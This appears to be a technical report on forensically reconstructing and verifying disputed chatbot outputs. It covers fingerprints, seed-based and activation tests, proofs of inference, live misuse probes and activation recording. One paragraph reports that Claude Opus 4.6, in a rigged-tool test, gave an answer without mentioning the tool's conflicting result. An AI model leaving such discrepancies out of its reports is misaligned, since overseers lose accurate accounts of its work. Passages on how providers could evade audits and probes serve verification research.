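Between March and May 2026, six OpenAI model names returned 69,600 fingerprints in response to requests with the same prompt, seed, account and settings, and a temperature of zero. The four dated snapshots returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints each, and the two aliases returned 137 and 223. No fingerprint appeared in more than 18.8% of any name's replies.

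This doesn't show that OpenAI kept changing the weights, because a fingerprint can change with the hardware or the serving software. OpenAI has not published exactly what goes into it. Still, the alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two gpt-4o snapshots, as expected if the alias led to the August version. If OpenAI kept a table linking each fingerprint to a full configuration, a stored fingerprint could help it rebuild the set-up behind a disputed reply. An outsider can only see whether two replies came from set-ups with the same fingerprint.

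OpenAI now marks this field as deprecated in its API reference, and Ristea and Mavroudis found that the company's newer interface omits it. The older interface still returns the model name, the time, an ID for the reply and sometimes the service tier that handled the request. A customer who stores these details can give them to the provider to search for in its logs.

Customers can also check for drift by regularly sending a fixed prompt and storing the log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its candidate tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that simple statistics on these values can reveal a change as small as one step of further training. However, only 23% of the services its researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A dated series of these values would show roughly when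 a system changed, but not what its internal state was before the change.

### Retired models

A provider may shut down a model before a dispute over its output is settled. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. It shut down the May 2024 snapshot of gpt-4o, which had the fewest fingerprints in the survey, on 23 October 2026, and is due to shut down the first GPT-5 snapshot, from August 2025, on 11 December. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but it doesn't commit on that page to keeping the weights. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked the company to publish a policy on what happens to the weights.

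In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retirement and keep the transcripts with a report on the model's deployment. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the promise ends with the company and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights.

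The promise to preserve weights already matters for the 2025 faults. Anthropic retired the original Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*, so replaying a Sonnet 4 reply from August 2025 now depends on the preserved weights.

Reconstructing the system that produced a disputed output would require much more than the model's weights. Anthropic has committed to keeping weights, but not old server software, compilers or chips, the probes and thresholds it used to monitor a model, or the safety classifiers around it. Its stated reasons for keeping the weights are safety, research, users' attachment to particular models and the models' possible welfare. None of these requires a bit-for-bit copy of a server. A court order could require a company to preserve more, but only what still exists when the order arrives.

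Keeping a retired model available doesn't solve this either. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to Opus 3, which the company retired in January 2026, and others can request API access. Anthropic has not promised the same for its other models, because the cost grows with each one it serves. Opus 3 presumably now runs on current software, without the sampler that may have dropped tokens in September 2025. An outsider could use it to check how the model tends to behave, but couldn't read its activations through a chat window.

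With an open-weight model, the firm's expert can avoid much of this dependence. Anyone can download the files and compute a hash, a short string that changes if even one bit of a file changes. Git, which many developers use to publish model files, identifies each commit by a hash of its contents. Ristea and Mavroudis contrast commits with branches, which move by design, and tags, which a maintainer can move or delete. If the chatbot company recorded the commit when it installed the model, both sides in the dispute could obtain the same weights and chat template years later, even if the developer had closed.

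The commit identifies only the published files. A company that rented the model from a host would still need evidence that the host had run those files without quantizing or altering them, and the Kimi results are a good reason not to assume that it did. A company that ran the model on its own servers could record the commit together with the server software's version and settings, and could replay the reply without anyone's permission.

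## Testing whether a disputed transcript came from the claimed model

Replaying any text through a model produces activations, so an expert also needs evidence that this model produced the disputed transcript. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues published two tests that can help, called DiFR (divergence from reference). Token-DiFR compares the words with the random numbers the sampler used. Activation-DiFR compares replayed activations with fingerprints the server stored while generating the text.

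Both tests have to tolerate rounding differences, because a replay rarely matches the original bit for bit. The expert first replays outputs from configurations known to be correct and records the size of the differences. If the average difference for a transcript is well outside that range, the transcript probably came from a different model or configuration.

### Checking the words against the seed

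The sampler adds noise from the Gumbel distribution to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigned it. An expert who knows the seed can regenerate the noise, add it to the scores from a replay, and see which token the sampler should have picked.

The Token-DiFR score for a position is the gap between the total of the token that the replay picks, *v*, and the total of the token in the transcript, *t*:

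gap = (*s*ᵥ + *T* · *z*ᵥ) − (*s*ₜ + *T* · *z*ₜ)

The gap is zero if the two tokens match. Karvonen and colleagues cap the gap so that a few extreme values can't dominate the average, and they assign the cap to any token that top-k or top-p would have excluded from the replay.

Suppose the model in the fraud example is sampled at temperature 1 and has three candidates for the word after "the firm was", with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

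| Candidate | Score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| acquitted | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| convicted | 1.3 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| cleared | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

With this seed, the sampler should have picked "acquitted", which has a total of 2.4. If the transcript contains "acquitted", the gap is 0. If it contains "convicted", which has a total of 0.3, the gap is 2.4 − 0.3 = 2.1, which is hard to attribute to rounding. If the noise for "convicted" had been 1.09, its total would have been 2.39, and the gap of 0.01 would be very weak evidence of a mismatch because rounding on the server could have reversed the two.

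An expert without the seed would know only that the model gave "convicted" a 30% chance, which is unremarkable. Tests that don't use the seed typically measure how probable the whole text is under the model, using its average negative log probability (cross-entropy). Cross-entropy needs five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect some faults, such as quantization. It is also easy to evade. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its average matched the original's, detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model.

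### What Token-DiFR detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B in nine configurations each. Five were the legitimate configurations from their token-matching comparison, with vLLM in bf16 on an H200 GPU as the reference. Each of the other four contained a deliberate error: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. Each configuration generated about a million tokens in reply to 2,000 prompts, and the researchers replayed all the outputs on the reference configuration.

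The 4-bit models matched at 92% to 93% of positions, compared with over 98% for most of the correct set-ups, so most of their tokens show no evidence of the error. Even runs with the wrong seed matched at 76% to 85% of positions, because often only one token is likely to be sampled.

The test therefore needs evidence from many tokens. The researchers drew random batches of up to 10,000 tokens from each configuration, averaged the scores in each batch, and trained a simple classifier on half of the data to separate correct from faulty configurations. On the other half, the classifier detected 4-bit weights with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit cache typically took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens.

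These results depend on which set-ups the expert accepts as correct. With the mixture-of-experts model, rounding differences between A100 and H200 GPUs hid both the change in temperature and a simulated bug that made the sampler choose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. When the researchers also accepted HuggingFace's software, the 8-bit cache became hard to detect. On matched hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to find even the smallest errors.

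How the expert combines the scores also affects what the test can detect. On the mixed GPUs, averaging missed the sampler bug even in large batches, but using only the largest gaps, roughly one token in 10,000, detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

At temperature zero, sampling adds no noise, so anyone with the weights can run the test without a seed. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that host Llama-3.1-8B. Groq's results fell between the researchers' own bf16 and 8-bit-cache runs, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of an 8-bit model, which is what it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. At least two of these three used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows that a host's set-up differs from the reference, but it doesn't prove tampering. A host could also pass such an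 audit by serving the full model only at temperature zero.

The test also requires the exact sampling procedure. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. To check a reply generated this way, an expert would need the draft model and a record of whether each token was accepted, resampled after a rejection, or added as a bonus when the main model accepted every proposal. Karvonen and colleagues describe this check but have not tested it.

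### Fingerprints of the activations

Activation-DiFR measures the forward pass directly. At chosen tokens, the server multiplies the activation *a* by a random matrix *P* with only a few rows and stores the result:

*f* = *P* · *a*

If the random matrix *P* has eight rows, multiplying an activation of 4,096 numbers by it produces a fingerprint of eight numbers. The expert multiplies the replayed activation by the same matrix and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so activations that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart.

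Rounding the weights to 4 bits shifts the activations even when the model chooses the same word, so every activation fingerprint contributes evidence. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, fingerprints from two tokens detected 4-bit weights with an AUROC above 0.999, while Token-DiFR needed 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit cache took about 16 to 20 tokens. The test doesn't require the sampling seed, but the server must have stored the fingerprints when it generated the output.

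The older *TOPLOC* method stores the 128 largest entries of the last layer's activation once every 32 tokens, because large entries are less sensitive to rounding. At the 2,048th token of 2,000 Llama replies, 99.5% of these entries had the same exponent (the power of two in the number's scientific notation) when recomputed, compared with 91.5% of all entries. The method encodes the entries as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. The checker accepts a replay if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the remaining digits are close enough.

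In *TOPLOC*'s tests, no correct bf16 replay had more than 28 mismatched exponents, even across different GPUs and attention kernels. Hidden changes to the prompt, including a short instruction to praise tacos, produced at least 67. If the chatbot company had lost its standing instructions and an investigator guessed at them, a stored fingerprint could reveal a wrong guess. It would be less reliable at detecting small changes in wording, a limitation listed in *TOPLOC*.

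A fingerprint also limits how an expert can run the replay. *TOPLOC* always rejected bf16 fingerprints when the checker replayed in fp32 and applied its fp32 thresholds. An expert who replays in fp32 to get a stable probe result would therefore need a separate bf16 replay to check the fingerprint.

Karvonen and colleagues compared how much storage Activation-DiFR and *TOPLOC* needed to detect an 8-bit cache with an AUROC of at least 0.999. For Llama on matched GPUs, Activation-DiFR needed about 0.3 bytes per token and *TOPLOC* about 0.6. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, served on an A100 and checked on an H200, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and *TOPLOC* 32.

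### Did the model choose the text?

Matching fingerprints show that the text and activations are consistent with the model's weights, but not that the model generated the text. A company could run a sentence typed by an employee through the model and store the resulting activations. *TOPLOC* acknowledges that a provider could also generate a reply with a cheaper model, run it once through the claimed model, and pass the check. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model using text generated on untrusted machines, therefore checked the sampling separately from the *TOPLOC* fingerprints.

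A sampling seed can close much of this gap, because the model's scores and the seed together nearly determine the text. How much a match proves depends on when the seed was fixed and on the length of the reply. Llama's sampled tokens had an average cross-entropy of 0.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of 60% each. A random seed would reproduce a given 30-token reply about once in

1 / 0.6³⁰ ≈ 4.5 million tries.

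A forger needs only one pass through the model to get the scores and can then test each seed with little computation, so trying many seeds is feasible. But for 500 tokens the odds of a match are about one in 10¹¹¹, so a matching seed would be strong evidence even if the provider disclosed it late. This assumes that a known procedure generates all the noise from a single seed, since a provider free to choose the noise separately for each token could fit any text.

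A late seed also lets the provider generate many genuine replies and keep the one it prefers, together with its seed. If the model writes "convicted" in 30% of its replies, a few attempts would produce a reply without it. Committing to the seed in advance prevents this. The provider might publish a hash of a secret key, then derive the seed for each request from the key and a random number supplied by the user. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that derives the seed from a number supplied by the client. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) commits to the sampling key and uses numbers from both the client and the provider, but doesn't protect against a provider that keeps trying new numbers of its own.

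A simpler method is for the operator to log the reply when sending it, sign a hash of the token IDs, seed and fingerprints, and send the user the signature with the reply. If either side later changes its copy, it will no longer match the signed hash. Song objects that such a receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion, and *TensorCommitments* (2026) similarly notes that a provider can commit to a transcript that a different model produced. The objection is weaker in a dispute over an ordinary reply than in an audit for systematic cheating, since the operator usually has no reason to forge a log before anyone has complained. A log created after the complaint would deserve much less trust.

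Attested hardware shifts some of the trust from the operator to the chip's manufacturer. The chip signs a statement identifying the software it is running, and anyone can check the signature. Song points out that users still have to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and that this attestation requires particular GPUs and doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which also run Claude. Attestation identifies the program but not its output, so the attested program would also have to sign the transcript.

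### What the tests can show about one reply

Detecting a faulty server is easier than assessing one reply, because the expert can keep collecting tokens from a server, but the fraud reply has only 500. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, counting only thresholds that falsely flag at most 1% of correct batches. The AUROCs are rescaled so that guessing still scores 0.5.

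| Error | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 1,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.998 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.507 |

With 500 tokens, Token-DiFR should therefore reliably detect a wrong seed and probably 4-bit weights, but it would usually miss an 8-bit cache. The AUROC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights allows more false alarms than this table does. Activation-DiFR is much better at detecting quantization, but it can't detect a wrong seed because the seed doesn't affect the forward pass for a given text.

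The researchers also drew each batch at random from many replies, so the tokens covered varied subjects. A single reply may provide less evidence, especially if it is formulaic, because highly predictable words match under any seed.

Checking the seed is still a powerful test for a reply of this length. At the match rates measured for Llama, about 5 of the 500 tokens should differ from the replay if the seed is right, and about 120 if it is wrong. The check would expose a fully invented reply but not a single changed word, which would add only one mismatch to the five.

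To test whether a word was changed, the expert can check the size of the gap at that position. Among Llama's correct tokens in the reference configuration, about 1 in 10,000 had a measurable gap above 1.93, and another 4 in 10,000 were excluded by top-k or top-p in the replay. A gap of 2.1 at "convicted" would therefore arise by chance about once in 2,000 tokens. If the expert chose the disputed word before the replay, that is good evidence that something went wrong there. An expert who searched all 500 tokens for a large gap would find one in about a fifth of correct replies.

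The same gap is weaker evidence if the replay runs on different hardware. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on an A100 and the replay on an H200, between 0.2% and 1.1% of correct tokens had gaps that large. The gap also doesn't identify the cause, which could be an edit or a faulty sampler like the one behind Claude's dropped tokens in 2025.

Adding or removing words should be easier to detect. vLLM gives each request one random number generator and draws new noise from it at each step. If somebody deletes a token, every later token is paired with the wrong noise, and the match rate for those tokens should fall to that of a wrong seed. Retokenizing a saved text can cause the same shift by merging two tokens, so the expert needs the original token IDs to distinguish an edit from retokenization.

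All of these tests require the weights. For a closed model, the firm's expert would have to work inside the provider or rely on the provider to run the test.

### Cryptographic proofs and their cost

With a cryptographic proof, the checker does not need the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to specific weights without disclosing them. With each reply, it supplies a proof that a defined calculation on those weights and the prompt produced the output. Anyone can check the proof without rerunning the model.

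Early proof systems were far too slow for a chatbot. *TOPLOC* cites 986 seconds per token for zkLLM to generate a proof on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, and estimates 23 days for a 2,000-token reply. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduce the work by proving only a sample of the calculation. Their system divides the calculation into chunks, commits to the activations at every boundary between them, and then proves the chunks that touch the prompt and the answer, plus a few chosen at random.

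Lim and Yong's run on Llama-2-70B took about 13.9 hours, not counting 5.4 hours of one-time preparation. Most of that time went to running an integer version of the model on a single processor thread, so the total mostly reflects an unoptimized program rather than the time the proof needs. Committing to all 163 chunks and proving five of them took about 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. However, the model's context held at most eight tokens, while the fraud example has 2,500.

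The proof covers little of the calculation. Three of the five chunks were chosen at random from 161, so a single false chunk had about a 1.9% chance of being caught. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 160 independent audits, and a disputed reply is unlikely to get that many. If the provider had kept the intermediate results, an auditor could instead ask for proofs of more chunks, up to all of them. Lim and Yong have not done this for the 70-billion-weight model.

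The auditor has to select chunks using a fresh random number supplied after the provider has committed. If the provider knew the selection in advance, it could put its false values in the other chunks. If the selection depends only on the provider's own commitment, the provider can keep changing a false value until the selection misses it, at about 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on the small model GPT-2. Sampling can be weaker in other designs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one in which an auditor follows one path through the network, and the chance of detection per path can't exceed 1 divided by the width of the widest layer.

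Solberg's *Sable* sharply reduces the cost of proving the whole calculation. On one GPU, a proof for 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5, enough for the fraud example's prompt and reply, costs 6.4 cents. It takes 92.5 seconds, which is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The proof covers every generated token and the sampling with the client's number, so it can show that the model generated the text. The proof is 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

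*Sable* doesn't hide the weights completely. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so the system suits open models and trusted auditors. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and, according to Solberg, proves text from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, at about 111 tokens per second on one H100. But it doesn't check the sampling, and by default each proof covers only one token.

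Both systems prove runs of a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely next token as the bf16 model at only 86.3% of positions. If the chatbot ran in bf16, an expert using *Sable* after the dispute could prove only a replay on a slightly different model, with slightly different activations. That wouldn't prove that the bf16 model wrote the reply. Lim and Yong likewise say that proving such a replay with their own system is no evidence that the earlier floating-point run took place. For the proof to cover the disputed reply, the chatbot company would have had to serve the whole-number model from the start.

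Song's *FlashProve-Next* works with ordinary floating-point servers. The server records intermediate results while generating text, and a separate program later proves randomly chosen parts of the calculation, allowing for rounding. So far Song has produced complete proofs only for small models, including one for Qwen3-0.6B that took 450 seconds of GPU time.

Its default settings are designed to catch a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, and they allow errors in just under half of the generated tokens. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee. If somebody replaced a 30-token sentence in the 500-token fraud reply, only about 6% of its tokens would be wrong. The proof could still pass with the error limit set to 10%, the strictest limit for which Song reports the proving work. Proving at that limit takes about 6.6 times as much work as at the default.

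## Recording activations while a model is in service

An operator could copy a model's activations while they are still in the server's memory, so that investigators would not have to replay a reply later and check the replay. Large providers already read activations on live traffic to detect misuse, and researchers at Google and Anthropic described their methods in two papers in January 2026.

### Probes on live traffic

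*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main probe reads the activations of a single middle layer at every token of the prompt, before the model starts to reply. It scores each token, takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, and keeps the highest average. If that average is above a threshold, the service can intervene instead of letting the model answer.

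The probe needs little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Its weighted error rate was 2.64%, against 2.04% for a monitor that asks Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash brought the error below that of either method alone, though the error bars were wide. Google used the findings when it deployed misuse probes in Gemini, but the researchers don't identify which version it chose.

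Anthropic's probe runs while the model is writing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use it to catch attempts to get Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe they tested reads every layer at every token. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two results:

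final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic tried the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system used 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous one, and the probe accounted for very little of that. The researchers estimate that an all-layer probe on a model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running a model with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion per token.

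Neither team discusses, in the main text of its paper, whether the company keeps the activations or the scores. Anthropic's design doesn't require it to keep either. To avoid reacting to a single odd token, the probe uses a running average, and the server has to remember only that one number between tokens. An earlier Anthropic study, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used this rule:

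running score = 0.5 × newest token's score + 0.5 × previous running score

Suppose the chatbot company had a similar probe for false statements, and it reacted strongly to the word "convicted". That token would have a weight of one half in the running score at first, but only 1/2,048 ten tokens later. By the end of the reply, the running score would show no trace of the word. The earlier study kept the highest running score, which would preserve the reaction but not its position. To show later how its probe responded to a particular word, an operator has to log the score at every token. If it adds the probe's score to a second classifier's score, it also has to log each score separately, because they can't be recovered from the sum.

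The trained probe also needs to be preserved. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data, because results varied noticeably between starts. An expert who retrained a lost probe on the same data would probably get a slightly different one.

None of these probes would have helped in the fraud case. They are designed to detect dangerous requests, not false statements, and the Google probes are applied only to the prompt.

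### How much space activations take

Suppose the chatbot's model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, and the operator stores each number in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. Then

one layer: 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes per token

all layers: 32 × 8,192 = 262,144 bytes per token

vLLM's developers give a figure that agrees with this. They put four layers of activations for 8,000 tokens in fp16 at 268 MB, and consider that too much to send back inside an ordinary response.

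For the 2,500 tokens of the fraud example, the activations take about 20 MB for one layer and 655 MB for all layers, while the token IDs take 10 KB. A service that handles a billion tokens a day would produce about 8 TB of activations a day from one layer, or 262 TB from all of them, and 4 GB of token IDs.

Larger models need more storage. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of what Gemma 4 31B represents just before it answers a question, saved 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers for a single token, which takes 0.67 MB at 16 bits per number. Saving the same vectors for every token of the fraud exchange would take 1.7 GB.

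Researchers who publish activations usually save only a sample. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, 2026) released about 3 TB of activations from 11 open models working on 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic. They kept five layers and every tenth token. The models have between 28 and 64 layers, so a record of every layer and token would have been roughly 55 to 130 times as large, or 170 to 380 TB. A service processing a billion tokens a day would produce 3 TB in about nine hours if it recorded just one layer.

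Kramár and colleagues at Google also had trouble with the volume of activations. They worked with prompts of up to a million tokens, and one layer's activations for a million-token prompt would take 8 GB at the width assumed here. The activations for long prompts didn't fit in the memory of the chips used for training, and moving the data in and out made training 22 times as expensive as it was on short prompts.

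An operator could save the KV cache instead. *Working Around the Compute Ceiling* (Schelpe, 2026) describes Galahad, a product that writes caches to disk so that a model doesn't have to process the same document twice. For a text of 96,726 tokens, Gemma 4 31B's cache took 17.1 to 17.2 GB with two serving programs and 39.0 GB with SGLang. At the smaller size, the cache takes about 177 KB per token, or 440 MB for the fraud exchange.

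A probe trained on activations can't read a cache directly. But an investigator with the cache for everything before the word "convicted" could recompute the activations at that word by running that single token through the model with the cached keys and values. Schelpe reports that, in a test on a smaller Gemma model, a cache restored after a restart gave exactly the same 262,144 next-token scores as before.

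Servers don't normally keep caches long enough for them to be used as evidence in a later dispute. According to Schelpe, vLLM and SGLang hold reusable entries in GPU memory, discard them when space runs short, and lose them all when the process restarts. Other systems move entries to ordinary memory or disk, where they can last longer. These caches exist to save computing time, so how long an entry lasts depends on how busy the server is and how much space it has. If an investigator asks for a cache weeks later, it will probably be gone unless the operator deliberately saved it.

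### Five policies for keeping records

The table compares five policies for the 32-layer model. The fingerprint sizes are based on the 0.3 to 7.25 bytes per token that Karvonen and colleagues needed to detect an 8-bit cache, and the score log size is based on an assumed 4 bytes per token.

| What the operator keeps | Fraud exchange | A billion tokens | What an investigator can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
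| Activations from every layer | 655 MB | 262 TB | Apply any probe, old or new, to the original numbers |
| Activations from one layer | 20 MB | 8 TB | Apply any probe designed for that layer |
| Probe scores only | 10 KB per probe | 4 GB per probe | See what the probe reported and try other thresholds |
| Fingerprints only | 1 to 18 KB | 0.3 to 7 GB | Check somebody else's replay |
| Token IDs, with replay on demand | 10 KB | 4 GB | Recompute every layer approximately, if the weights survive |

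Recording every layer is most useful when a replay would fail, as it might have after the corruption fault on Claude's TPU servers in 2025. The recording would contain any faulty activations and preserve the effects of the batch, the GPU and any steering, even if the operator logged none of them. For most services, though, the cost would be hard to justify for a few disputed replies.

Saving one layer cuts the storage by a factor of 32, but the operator has to guess which layer a future tool will need. Google's researchers chose a middle layer. Anthropic's probe missed about 1.4% of a set of known attacks when it read all the layers, and more when it read fewer. An investigator who has the weights can compute the later layers from the saved one, but can't recover the earlier ones in the same way.

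A log of scores takes up very little space, and an investigator can apply a stricter or looser threshold to it. But if the probe was badly trained or looked for the wrong property, the investigator has no saved activations to examine. The chatbot company might have a complete log of scores for prompt injection but no information about whether the model was inventing a conviction.

Fingerprints are too condensed to run a probe on, but the operator can check a replay against them if it also keeps the tokens. Keeping the tokens, fingerprints and one probe's scores for the fraud exchange would take less than 40 KB, about a five-hundredth of the space needed for one layer of activations.

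Replay on demand requires someone to keep the weights. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB in bf16, the same as one-layer recordings of about 780 exchanges like this one. One copy is enough to replay every reply the model wrote, so for a busy service, keeping the weights takes much less storage than recording. The operator still has to keep the settings described earlier, and rounding can occasionally change the verdict, as Khatri found.

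An operator can also save activations only for traffic that a probe flags. If it saved one layer for the 5.5% of traffic that a probe like Anthropic's escalates, a billion tokens a day would produce about 0.45 TB of data instead of 8 TB. The weakness is that the operator keeps only what the probe flags, and a probe for weapons requests would not have flagged a question about a firm's legal history.

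Saving one layer's activations for all traffic for a limited time avoids that gap. Thirty days of recordings would take about 250 TB. Anthropic needed 30 days to fix its routing fault in 2025, so a 30-day window would have been just long enough to recover the first misrouted replies. But the firm in the fraud example might not learn of the chatbot's claim until months after the recording had expired.

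### Reading old records with new tools

The choice between saving scores and saving activations matters more as tools for reading activations improve. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. An operator that had saved activations in January could have applied the method to them in May, but one that had saved only scores would have needed the tokens and weights to recompute the activations first.

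A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, both initially copies of the model under study. One receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The other produces an approximate reconstruction of the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so a description has to contain much of the information in the activation. The evaluated NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

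Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, the model had to use a tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A second technique, which traces the internal features that contributed to an output, supported that explanation. A log of scores from an ordinary misuse probe would not have contained this information.

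NLA descriptions also often include details that were never in the text, such as the name of a historical source that the passage didn't mention. General themes are more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. An expert should therefore read the descriptions for a run of tokens around the word "convicted". The researchers studied repetition over the last ten tokens of each text. If an operator saved activations only for the final token of each prompt, which is enough for some probes, the expert would have no neighbouring descriptions to compare.

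Each of the three NLAs that Anthropic compared for its Claude models reads one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In a 32-layer model that would be around layer 21, so a recording of layer 16 made for a middle-layer probe would be from the wrong layer. Anthropic released its training code, along with trained NLAs for several popular open models. If the chatbot ran on one of those models, the firm's own expert could use the method on a replay.

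### Recording tools and server speed

Ko and colleagues' vLLM Hook can copy a model's activations without changing its calculation, and it can also steer the model. Its configuration file sets which layers and token positions to capture. The tool can return the captured values with the reply or save them to disk under a run ID.

The public page for IBM's *vLLM.hook* lists options for saving files in the background or while the server waits. Capturing only the last token takes the same time regardless of prompt length. IBM also suggests using the tool to investigate mistakes after they happen. In its example, a bank's model occasionally recommends a rival's similarly named product, and the bank feeds the faulty outputs back through the tool to find which internal connections caused the error.

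vLLM now has a recording feature of its own. It saves activations from chosen layers in files together with the token IDs, according to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, an article from the group behind a competing tool called DMI. Storing the two together is helpful in a dispute, because it ties each activation to the token that the server processed.

Recording activations can slow a server by interrupting the GPU's work or by capturing too many values. The usual method attaches a small Python program to each layer. GPUs run fastest when they can repeat a prepared sequence of operations without consulting the main processor, and these programs interrupt that sequence. The current version of vLLM Hook instead builds the copying step into the sequence. Ko and colleagues describe the remaining slowdown as small but give no figure. They also warn that capturing too many values can make a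 server much less usable.

The other limit is the speed of the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Capturing all 32 layers at 10,000 tokens per second would produce 2.6 GB of data per second. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI, which deals with this by copying each value into a reserved area of GPU memory and moving it out in the background. If the data still arrives faster than the connection can carry it, the operator can slow the model down or skip some requests.

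Several groups have measured the overhead of recording activations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, timed copying one layer's activations in a 7-billion-weight model. The developers of *vLLM-Lens*, a research tool, recorded one layer at every token while a 30-billion-weight model wrote 1,000 replies. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* compared DMI with vLLM's own extraction feature on a small Qwen model, but did not count the time needed to save the files.

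| Test | What the tool captured | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, one request at a time | One layer | Too small to measure |
| *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, eight at a time | One layer | 0.067% |
| *vLLM-Lens* | One layer, all tokens | About 20% |
| ProjectDMX, vLLM's own feature, one prompt at a time | Selected layers | 20.4% |
| ProjectDMX, DMI, one prompt at a time | Several kinds of internal value | 14.0% |
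| Yu and colleagues, DMI, offline batches | Various | 0.4% to 6.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, DMI, live requests | Various | About 6% |

The tests used different models and workloads, so their figures can't be used to rank the tools. The very small figures for a single layer cover only the copying, not the probe or the storage. It seems that a well-designed recorder can capture some activations while slowing the server by a few percent, and that a simple one may slow it by a fifth. The slowdown may shrink further, since most of these tools are less than a year old.

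Recording can also change the activations it is meant to preserve. A GPU sometimes keeps a value in fp32 between operations and rounds it only at the end. If a recorder copies the value in between, the GPU has to store it in bf16 first, which adds a rounding step. Yu and colleagues found that most capture points left a small Qwen model's output identical to the last bit, but capturing the attention step's queries and keys in bf16 changed it. Anyone reproducing a reply from a server with such a recorder should also run the recorder during the replay.

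Recordings can also have gaps when a server reuses cached entries for shared text, such as the chatbot company's standing instructions. Those tokens don't go through the layers again, so there are no activations to copy and the recording might begin partway through the prompt. An operator could turn off the reuse and process the same text repeatedly, or save the activations when the server first computes them and link later requests to that file. The operator also needs to log any requests the recorder skipped, or an investigator won't know whether a recording is missing because of a fault, a policy or a deletion.

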